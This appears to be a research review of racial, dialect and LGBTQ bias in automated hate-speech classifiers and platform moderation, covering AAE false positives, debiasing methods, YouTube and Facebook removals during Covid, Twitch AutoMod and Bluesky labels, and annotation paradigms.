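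| Training collection | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Hatebase | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Hatebase | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
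| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, labelled Waseem's collection, yet the classifier trained on it still called black-aligned tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. The only label clearly applied more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism", by the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's collection (0.3%, against 0.1% of black-aligned tweets). The racist examples in that collection are mostly anti-Muslim, so the classifier was trained on little racism against Black people.

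### Telling annotators who is speaking

To find out whether annotators misjudge AAE because they lack context, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid piecework. They chose 1,351 tweets from the Hatebase and Founta collections and obtained five judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions, with different workers in each. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its inferred dialect. The third saw the author's likely race, which the team derived from the dialect. All the workers answered two questions: whether the tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the shares who answered "yes" about AAE tweets:

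| | Tweet only | Tweet and dialect | Tweet and likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the control group are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. The annotators of the original collections saw only the text. If knowing a fact about the author changes so many answers, those annotators' labels do not reliably show how the author's own community would read the tweets.

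The experiment can't show that the information about dialect or race did this by itself. The extra instructions also explained that certain words, such as the suffix "-ass", are harmless when Black people use them, and worked examples marked "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game" as not toxic. This guidance may have mattered more than the author's likely identity. The team acknowledges that some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three-quarters of the workers were white.

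The team also had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive. Fewer "yes" answers are an improvement only if the workers stopped objecting to harmless tweets and kept objecting to abusive ones. Even with the extra information, workers still said 30% of the time that the tweet could offend someone, although that question sets a low bar.

### Dialect or swear words

When a classifier flags AAE tweets twice as often as other tweets, this implies twice as many mistakes on AAE only if both groups of tweets break the rule equally often. Sap and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and add that checking it would require a deep understanding of social norms about profane and toxic speech. Davidson and colleagues could not check it either, because their black-aligned and white-aligned tweets had no labels for abuse.

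Real differences in abuse are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. The Founta classifier labeled 17.8% of black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. If 3% of the black-aligned tweets were abusive and the classifier caught them all, more than 80% of its flags on those tweets would be wrong. Real abuse could account for the gap of almost ten percentage points only if around one in ten black-aligned tweets were abusive, which is over three times the highest estimate for tweets in general.

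A difference in swearing is more plausible. If AAE speakers use more offensive words, some of the extra "offensive" flags fit that label's definition, but a platform that bans only hate speech would have no reason to act on them.

Swearing is hard to separate from dialect in this data, partly because the program infers dialect from words, and annotators find some of the words it associates with African American English (AAE) offensive. Sap and colleagues repeated their analysis, leaving out one word at a time, and nearly all the correlations remained. The exception was the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets that contained the N-word spelled with a final "-a". But this method can't rule out that a dozen swear words together produce a correlation. The test on people who stated their own race is better evidence because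 it doesn't infer dialect from their words. It still found a gap of about one and a half times. That gap may have been smaller because many African Americans rarely tweet in AAE.

The use of keyword searches to collect tweets also contributes to the correlation of 0.42. AAE speakers often use some Hatebase terms, so searching for those terms brought in a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, nearly all of which contained a word that annotators might object to. The correlation therefore applies to AAE in that collection and would probably be lower in a random sample.

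Biased labels, by contrast, make the measured false positive rate too low, because some of the classifier's mistakes are counted as correct. Suppose 100 AAE tweets are harmless, but annotators wrongly label 50 of them offensive. The classifier flags 45 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50. According to the labels, it has flagged 20 of 50 harmless tweets, a false positive rate of 40%. The true rate is 65%, because it has flagged 65 of 100 harmless tweets. For this reason, Xia and colleagues regard the published false positive rates for AAE as lower bounds.

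Davidson and colleagues tried to control for vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. One of their two words was the N-word with a final "-a", which was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets. They concluded that the disparities mostly persisted but were usually smaller. When this word was present, however, the classifiers trained on Hatebase and Founta, the two collections with the largest original gaps, put over 99% of tweets from both groups into one of their two abusive categories. The groups differed only in which category, with white-aligned tweets somewhat more likely to be classed as hate speech. The word alone was practically enough for these classifiers to flag a tweet. Classifiers trained on the other three collections flagged far fewer of the tweets, but they still flagged black-aligned ones more often.

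Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the role of vocabulary more directly in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained BERT, a more advanced type of classifier, on each of the two collections and ran both classifiers on 50,000 tweets that were very probably in AAE. They then replaced each swear word in roughly 6,000 tweets with an inoffensive word of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

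| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hatebase: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta: hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Replacing the words reduced the share of flagged tweets from 99% to 66% for one classifier and from 96% to 57% for the other. Some of the replacements failed. When the team checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. In other cases the new word probably still triggered the flag. Both classifiers still flagged "Brittany dry butt", for example. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed that censored tweets draw fewer flags, but found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of replacement words.

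Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues listed four kinds of typical AAE construction, such as "finna" (about to), "he be" for something that happens regularly, "ain't", and double negatives such as "don't never". The Hatebase classifier called 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive, and between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each kind of construction. The Founta classifier's figures also varied little. But every tweet in this comparison was in AAE, and the team did not rewrite any in standard grammar, so the result shows only that these constructions add little to an AAE tweet's existing risk of being flagged. A few of the listed phrases also contained swear words, which further complicates the comparison.

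Overall, the evidence suggests that vocabulary is the largest single cause of the gap. In Sap and colleagues' test, Perspective gave the sentence "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE. The harm to someone who wrote a friendly tweet is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters to developers, because a filter that was more lenient about swear words with no target would probably close much of the gap without having to infer anyone's dialect.

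### Mock insults and reclaimed slurs

Filters make similar mistakes with LGBTQ speech. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored drag queens' tweets with Perspective, which rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers drew on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the playful exchange of insults, which helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility from outsiders.

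The comparison does not give an error rate, because a white nationalist can state a hateful view politely, and a low score for such a post may be right by Perspective's definition of toxicity. But a website that removed the highest-scoring posts first would have started with the drag queens' posts.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* comes closer to measuring an error rate, because its researchers asked members of the community which posts were harmful. They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and chose 109 that used a slur, possibly without hostility. They replaced the slur with a blank, as in "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", and filled the blank with each of eight slurs in turn. Two of six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each sentence was harmful,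 once as if its author belonged to the group the slur names and once as if the author did not.

The annotators considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if written by an insider and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. Part of the difference came from their instructions, under which most types of harm, such as using a slur as an insult, counted only if the writer was an outsider. Insiders' posts were most likely to count as harmful if they applied the slur to somebody else. Outsiders' posts were less likely to count as harmful if they quoted, discussed or objected to the slur.

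The researchers tested Perspective, the open classifier Detoxify and three language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They gave the language models the same definition of harm as the annotators, in up to three versions of the prompt. The first version did not mention the author's identity. The second stated that the author was an insider. The third also gave four worked examples with explanations. These are the results for two of the models on posts by insiders:

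| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, identity not stated | 18% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 31% | 90% |
| Llama 2, identity not stated | 19% | 90% |
| Llama 2, identity and examples | 40% | 78% |

A program that flagged every sentence would have a precision of about 16%, and GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt did hardly better. Stating the author's identity without examples helped little, with Llama 2 reaching a precision of only 18%. The worked examples roughly doubled Llama 2's precision, but three out of five of its flags were still wrong. The examples also made Mistral more precise, but it then missed 72% of the harmful posts.

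The choice of slur also affected the models far more than the annotators. Under the basic prompt, it accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. Its effect on the models shrank as the prompts gave more context.

The researchers highlight the results for the 464 sentences that clearly came from an insider, for example because the author wrote "us". On these, every model's precision was even lower, between 4% and 8% with the basic prompt. They take this to mean that the models ignore clues about the author. However, the recall figures for these sentences are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful. With so few harmful posts, precision is bound to be low. On that estimate, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with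 about 80% of all the harmless insider posts. The rate is still very high, but the difference suggests that the clues helped a little.

The error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary posts that contain slurs, because the researchers chose only tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. All three language models also date from 2023 or earlier. A more lasting obstacle is that the right answer often depends on who wrote the post. A platform usually doesn't know that, and a hostile user could claim to belong to the group.

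### Repairing a classifier without new labels

Relabelling a large collection is slow and expensive, so several teams have tried to train a fairer classifier on the existing labels. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a program work against each other. In their program, an encoder converts a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to guess whether the tweet is in AAE.

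The encoder and the classifier first train together in the usual way. After that, training alternates between two steps. The adversary learns to detect AAE from the encoder's numbers. Then the encoder and the classifier adjust to make this quantity as small as possible:

α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (error of the adversary's guess, measured against a target of 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being AAE, meaning it can no longer use the numbers to recognise the dialect. Xia and colleagues set α, which balances the two goals, at 0.05 because a large value made validation accuracy collapse and a value near zero kept the program from learning what abuse is.

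On the Founta collection, the share of harmless African American English (AAE) tweets that the classifier labelled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On a separate set of 20,000 AAE tweets, which the team assumed were all harmless, the rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. The team did not report the rate for other tweets, so these results can't show whether the gap between dialects narrowed. On the Hatebase collection, however, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, which Xia and colleagues attributed to the shortage of harmless AAE tweets in that collection. Longer training removed more information about dialect, but accuracy eventually dropped sharply.

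*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) instead changed how much each training example counts. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this had some effect on racial bias.

Zhou and colleagues tested two further types of repair on the Founta collection, with "hateful" and "abusive" merged into one label, "toxic". One type pairs the main classifier with a deliberately crude second model whose only input is the suspect feature, such as the number of swear words or the probability that the text is AAE. Developers train the two together, so the crude model accounts for whatever the suspect feature can predict and the main classifier has to rely more on everything else. They then discard the crude model.

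The other type removes training examples that look too easy, on the theory that a model can get these right from superficial cues. AFLite discards the tweets that simple classifiers label correctly. DataMaps tracks how confident a model is in each tweet's label during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard. The team kept a third of the data with each method and trained a control classifier on a random third.

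Finally, they tried correcting the labels. They reasoned that a tweet in AAE and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, translate the AAE tweets labeled toxic. If a classifier classified the translation as harmless, they relabeled the original tweet harmless. One such tweet read "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!", which GPT-3 translated as "Retweet if you like this!" This procedure changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

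The table shows each classifier's false positive rate on AAE tweets and the share of tweets it flagged in a sample from users who had stated their race.

| Training | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Crude partner (dialect) | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
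| AFLite third | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hard third (DataMaps) | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

The classifier with corrected labels did best on both measures, but its lead is small. It reduced the ratio from 1.74 to 1.53, while discarding two-thirds of the data at random, with no attempt at fairness, reduced it to 1.60. Chance may explain some of the differences, because the sample contained 12,000 tweets and only about 9% of the people in the survey behind it were African American. Training on the hard third lowered the false positive rate on AAE almost as much, but it raised the ratio between authors because it reduced flags on white authors' tweets by more.

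The repairs worked better for swear words. The ordinary classifier flagged 64.7% of the harmless tweets that contained one. Pairing it with a crude model that used only swear words cut this to 43.7%, but overall accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 89.7%. Part of that drop may not reflect real errors, because if annotators wrongly labelled friendly swearing as toxic, a classifier that learns not to flag it will be marked wrong.

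Zhou and colleagues prefer better labels mainly because developers designed most of these repairs for tasks in which the labels are right and the model has merely found a shortcut to them. They found many wrong labels in the Founta collection, and a classifier can't learn that an insult was a greeting from data that labels it toxic. Their experiment only partly supports their preference, because it corrected labels using a classifier's rating of a GPT-3 translation, and GPT-3 often did little more than replace a slur or swear word. They warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and sometimes produces toxic text itself. They recommend having AAE speakers label the tweets instead.

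## From 2020: what platforms wrongly remove, and from whom

The error rates for African American English count posts flagged by researchers' own classifiers. On a platform, a human reviewer may overrule a flag and leave the post up. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers clear millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter. In March 2020, platforms sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic and began to act on more flags without a human check.

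### YouTube without most of its reviewers

The companies expected mistakes. Connecticut Public (2020) reported in March that the change could lead platforms to remove harmless posts and miss harmful ones.

YouTube said publicly that it chose to let its automated systems remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more rule-breaking videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

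| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | A later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,000 | about 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

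The 2019 counts come from Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). They may be slightly off, because YouTube corrected some of its appeals data a few months later. The 2020 removal counts come from Tubefilter (2020), and the appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last column comes from Google's *Transparency Report*.

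Between the first and second quarters of 2020, removals nearly doubled and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. Users appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters (2.7% and 2.9%), so a greater willingness to appeal does not explain why reinstatements grew faster than removals. Most likely, a larger share of the removals were wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the first quarter includes the last weeks of March, when reviewers had already gone home.

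By its own reckoning, YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos in three months. The true number is probably much higher, because uploaders did not appeal 97% of the removals. If half of all removals were wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, the total would be 5.7 million, but that is almost certainly too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The appeals data can't narrow the range much further.

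YouTube began bringing human reviewers back that September. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reported. According to YouGov, he also said that computers lack people's grasp of cultural context and nuance.

This episode is the closest thing to an experiment on human review at a large platform, but several things changed at once. People posted about different subjects, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that platforms adopted stricter rules on misinformation about the virus. YouTube's lower accuracy was partly a policy decision, so the rise in errors does not measure how much worse machines are than people when both aim for the same accuracy. The cases are also videos, and few can have involved hate speech. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*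 (2020) reports that child safety, spam and nudity accounted for 8.7 million of the 11.4 million removals.

### Facebook without most of its appeals

Facebook published separate figures for hate speech. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, compares them across three quarters in *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020).

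| Hate speech on Facebook, 2020 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts acted on | 9.5 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Appeals | 1.2 million | 29,900 | 41,000 |
| Posts restored without an appeal | 59,100 | 145,800 | 232,400 |

Facebook had already given a reason for the collapse in appeals that perplexed ADL. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, its vice-president for integrity, Guy Rosen (2020), wrote that Facebook could not always offer appeals because its reviewers were at home. Users could still say that they disagreed with a decision, and Facebook reviewed many of these cases and restored some posts. Rosen attributed the rise in posts that Facebook acted on to better automated detection in English, Spanish and Burmese. The share of hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95%.

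The figures don't show how many of the additional 13 million posts were harmless. Facebook restored about 0.6% of removed posts without an appeal in both of the first two quarters, and 1.1% in the third. The steady rate in the spring doesn't show that accuracy held up, because the number of restored posts depends on how hard a company looks for its mistakes. For graphic violence, Facebook restored 121,000 posts in the first quarter and 200 in the second, according to the Cato Institute. Its filters can't have become nearly perfect in three months, but with few appeals, hardly anyone was finding their errors.

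Instagram, which Facebook owns, had no appeals in the second quarter. EFF points to Instagram's removals for child nudity and sexual exploitation. In the first quarter, Instagram made about a million of these removals, and users won 16,200 appeals. In the second, it removed about half a million images and restored ten.

For posts about terrorism on Facebook, the share restored rose instead, from 3% to 6%. In the first quarter, when users could still appeal, Facebook restored 199,200 of the 6.3 million posts it had acted on. In the second, it restored 533,000 of 8.7 million without any appeal from users. The increase suggests that Facebook found a large batch of its own mistakes. EFF is particularly concerned about this category because filters have trouble distinguishing terrorist propaganda from recordings of war crimes, and the errors most affect Muslim and Arab communities.

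That November, Facebook also began to publish the prevalence of hate speech, meaning its share of all content views. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) put it at 10 to 11 views in every 10,000, and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) put it at 7 or 8 for the following quarter. Prevalence measures the hate speech that a platform fails to remove before people see it. It doesn't count the harmless posts that the platform removes, so a company can improve the figure by lowering its threshold for removal and taking down more hate speech and more harmless posts.

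### Why outsiders can rarely calculate an error rate

Nobody can work out a false positive rate from the YouTube and Facebook reports, because they give neither the number of harmless posts nor the number of those that the platform flagged. The reports give the number of removals, but outsiders can't reread the removed posts to see which were harmless. The reports also leave out the number of flags that reviewers rejected.

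Successful appeals are a poor substitute for a false positive rate. They give a minimum number of wrongful removals and some indication of precision among the posts whose authors complained, but calculating the rate also requires the number of harmless posts that stayed up. A platform that removed only one harmless post in 10,000 could still lose half its appeals if nearly everyone affected appealed. Appeals data published under European law is more detailed but has the same limitation.

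So researchers have instead asked users which of their posts had been removed, sent their own messages through a platform's filter, and studied a platform that publishes its moderation decisions.

### Which users lose posts

In 2021 Oliver Haimson and colleagues published *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*. They surveyed social media users about the posts and accounts that platforms had removed, compared groups statistically, and closely read participants' descriptions of what they had lost. Politically conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported more removals than other participants.

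The groups lost very different kinds of post. Conservatives described losing misinformation, including posts about Covid-19, and posts that platforms considered offensive, hateful or sexual. Haimson and colleagues concluded that many of these removals followed the platforms' rules. Transgender participants often lost posts that platforms had classed as adult content even though the posts complied with the rules. They also lost posts about transgender or queer issues and posts criticising a dominant group, such as men or white people. Black participants frequently lost posts about racism or racial justice. Many of the posts that transgender and Black participants lost either broke no rule or fell into what the researchers call a grey area.

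A high removal rate alone therefore does not show that a platform treats a group unfairly. All three groups had more posts removed than other people did, but the evidence of over-removal is much stronger for two of them.

This evidence still relies on memory. People may describe their own posts charitably, and a survey can't check a post that no longer exists. Removals that followed the platforms' rules will also do little to reassure anyone who thinks the rules themselves are biased against conservatives. The results fit the laboratory findings on identity terms and African American English, but they don't prove that classifiers caused these removals, because users usually can't tell whether a classifier or a person made the decision.

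### Harmless messages on Twitch

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Its AutoMod tool holds suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them. Twitch was an unusually good test site for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) because the researchers could open channels that nobody else was watching and use automated accounts to post hateful messages without exposing anyone to them.

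The researchers set all of AutoMod's discrimination filters to their strictest level and sent more than 107,000 messages from four research collections. They used separate accounts to record which messages appeared in the chat and which AutoMod held.

| Collection | Harmless messages blocked | Hateful messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 9% | 19% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 2% | 7% |
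| Implicit Hate Corpus | 3% | 6% |
| All four | 16% | 22% |

People wrote the DynaHate messages to fool classifiers, and AutoMod blocked the harmless ones as often as the hateful ones. Swearing seems to explain much of this. A language model that checked the errors found profanity in 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod blocked. Across three of the collections, it found no profanity in about 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed. AutoMod missed about 94% of the hateful messages in the two collections of implied hate, which expresses contempt without slurs.

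To test AutoMod's reliance on slurs, the team then took 110 hateful messages it had missed and replaced the name of each group with a slur for it. AutoMod blocked all 110. Because the messages were hateful in both versions, the test shows that slurs trigger the filter but doesn't measure how often it blocks harmless messages.

Twitch's rules permit certain words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" if the intent is clear. With this rule in mind, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and asked GPT-4o, a language model, to use each in positive, educational or neutral sentences. One sentence was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way", and another described ISIS as a terrorist organisation and called for education about its dangers. Twitch's AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences on its middle setting and 98.5% on its strictest.

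These percentages are far above the 16% for harmless messages overall because the researchers picked phrases likely to set off the filter. They show that AutoMod almost entirely ignores context once such a phrase appears, but they don't measure how often viewers write sentences like these. The 16% is not the rate for ordinary chat either, because the harmless messages in the four collections tend to resemble the hateful ones. In SBIC, the researchers counted a message as harmless unless every annotator had called it offensive, so annotators had disagreed about some of the blocked messages.

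A moderator can release a message that AutoMod holds, so a block on Twitch is closer to a flag than to a removal. In a fast-moving live chat the difference may not matter much, because the conversation has probably moved on by the time a busy streamer approves the message.

### Bluesky's public record

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes a live stream of all its posts and another of every label its moderation service attaches to them. Some labels hide a post by default and others put a warning in front of it, but users can change most of these settings. Few labels take a post down.

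Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analysed 10.6 million labels on posts from 2025. They sampled 1,000 posts, about 111 from each of nine categories. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was harmful under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the posts. The table shows six of the nine categories.

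| Label | Posts labelled | Mostly applied by | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,361,000 | Software | 100% |
| Sexual | 2,244,000 | Software | 86% |
| Graphic media | 94,000 | Software | 80% |
| Threat | 12,000 | People | 89% |
| Intolerant | 38,000 | People | 67% |
| Rude | 220,000 | People | 51% |

The overall precision of 83.7% gives each category equal weight, although Bluesky applied the "porn" label over 600 times as often as "threat". Precision is about 95% when each of the nine labels is weighted by how often Bluesky used it. Neither average is much use to people who argue about politics on Bluesky, because they mainly need to worry about the "rude" and "intolerant" labels.

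People apply both of those labels, so automation can't be the main reason for their low precision. One likely reason is that the researchers judged each reply without seeing the post it answered, while Bluesky's moderators may have seen the whole conversation. Of the sampled posts labeled "rude", 97% were replies. Across all categories, the researchers agreed with Bluesky on 91% of posts that started a conversation but only 72% of replies. Some of the apparent false positives are therefore probably correct labels.

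When the team looked more closely at 50 posts they had judged safe, they found three recurring problems. Some replies were impossible to judge without their context, people had different thresholds for rudeness and intolerance, and some images only looked harmful, such as body art that resembled self-harm, film stills and pop album covers. In the clearest case of a misread image, from elsewhere in the study, users posted an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. Bluesky gave it a self-harm label, which software applies in most cases.

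To find out what Bluesky misses, the team also judged 1,000 random posts. They considered 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%. All six had labels that software applies. Bluesky had missed all 17 harmful posts of the kinds it leaves to human moderators, who mostly see only what users report.

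The random sample also allows a rough estimate of the false positive rate, which is impossible for most platforms. Bluesky had labelled none of the 973 harmless posts, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4%. The label counts suggest a lower rate. From March to December 2025, Bluesky labelled about 1% of all posts. If 5% of those labels were wrong, it mislabelled about one harmless post in 2,000. Most of those errors would concern sexual images rather than opinions.

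That is a far lower rate than laboratory classifiers produced, but it comes from a cautious system that misses most of the harm. Bluesky's rules label an image only if it scores very high, such as 0.96 for self-harm. The researchers ran the published version of these rules on unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones, and found 36 that were harmful. Of these, 22 scored just below a threshold.

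### What a removal does to people

Researchers know about the harm mostly from what users report, and much less from measuring what users do afterwards. The largest measurement is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), in which Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments that scored just above the threshold for deletion with those just below it. Since the two sets are otherwise nearly alike, any later difference between the users who wrote them is probably due to the deletion.

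People whose comments Facebook deleted then commented less and broke fewer rules, and the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. The researchers infer that deletion discouraged rule-breaking rather than speech. This is some evidence against the fear that a single removal drives people away.

However, the study can't rule out self-censorship. It measured later rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so a person would appear to have improved whether they stopped insulting people or stopped using a harmless word that triggered the filter. It also did not separate people who wrote harmless comments from everyone else, and the two groups might react differently.

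Lost audience is easier to observe. Singh and colleagues found 206,724 cases in which Bluesky cancelled a label on a post. Half of the cancelled "rude" and "intolerant" labels were still in place 12 to 15 days after the author posted. By then, most people who would read a reply have already seen it, so a successful complaint mainly clears the author's name. Cancelled self-harm labels came off faster, after a median of 21 hours.

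According to Axios, 42% of the videos YouTube removed in spring 2020 had no views. The uploaders lost whatever audience those videos would have had, though nobody can say how large it would have been. A video that breaks YouTube's rules normally earns its channel a "strike", and repeated strikes can close the channel. Most of these uploaders avoided that penalty because YouTube gave no strikes during this period for videos it had removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke a rule.

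Evidence of distrust comes mostly from surveys. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Of these users, 18% thought the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say that they would post again. Some of the users had no doubt broken a rule, so the figures describe reactions to removals in general, not only wrongful ones. The survey also did not measure whether users actually posted again.

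Individual cases show other kinds of harm, but not how common they are. The Dangerous Speech Project, which studies speech that can incite violence, collected several from March 2020. Facebook blocked a *New Yorker* writer's advice on how to stop the virus from spreading, classing it as spam. It also restricted the accounts of volunteers who had sewn masks for medical workers and offered them on the site. Readers and hospitals lost out too, and would not have known that the advice and masks had been offered.

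EFF argues that inconsistent treatment may lead people to censor themselves. This is plausible but hard to test, because a post that someone decides not to write leaves no record. Lost income is also poorly documented. YouTube reports how many videos it reinstates, but not what they would have earned while they were down or how many creators gave up and left.

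## From 2021: written labelling rules in place of personal judgement

A platform's filter is supposed to enforce the platform's rules, but much of the public training data instead records whether a few paid annotators thought a post was hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that anyone who commissions labels should decide in advance whether they want annotators' opinions or the consistent application of one rule.

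### Opinions or a rule

In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view of a post. Researchers can use these labels like survey responses, to study who finds what offensive or to predict how users will react. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one written rule, whatever they think of the post. A social media company needs prescriptive labels because it already has rules. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

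When annotators are asked for their opinions, a split vote may reflect a real difference of opinion, though it is hard to tell from carelessness. If they were all applying the same rule, a split means that someone misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, and the developer can find out which and fix it.

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets and judged that two of the most influential, Waseem and Hovy's collection and the Hatebase collection, fitted neither description. One of Waseem and Hovy's criteria was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which annotators had to decide for themselves. The Hatebase definition depended partly on the author's intent, which annotators had to guess.

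Data like this is poor evidence of what people think, because the definition influences the answers and only about three people label each post. It is also poor for teaching a rule, because each annotator fills the gaps in the definition differently. A platform that trained a filter on it would enforce a mixture of opinions that nobody had chosen and that users couldn't look up.

### The same 200 tweets under three instructions

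To test how much the instructions matter, the team recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 tweets from the Hatebase collection as hateful or not. The original annotators had split two to one on each tweet.

The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group had to set their feelings aside and use detailed guidelines to decide whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted either a protected group or people for belonging to one.

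| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement of 73.9% sounds respectable, but kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first group's figures imply a chance agreement of about 67%, the level two people would reach if each gave the same answer four times out of five without reading the tweets. Kappa is therefore (0.739 − 0.674) ÷ (1 − 0.674), or 0.20.

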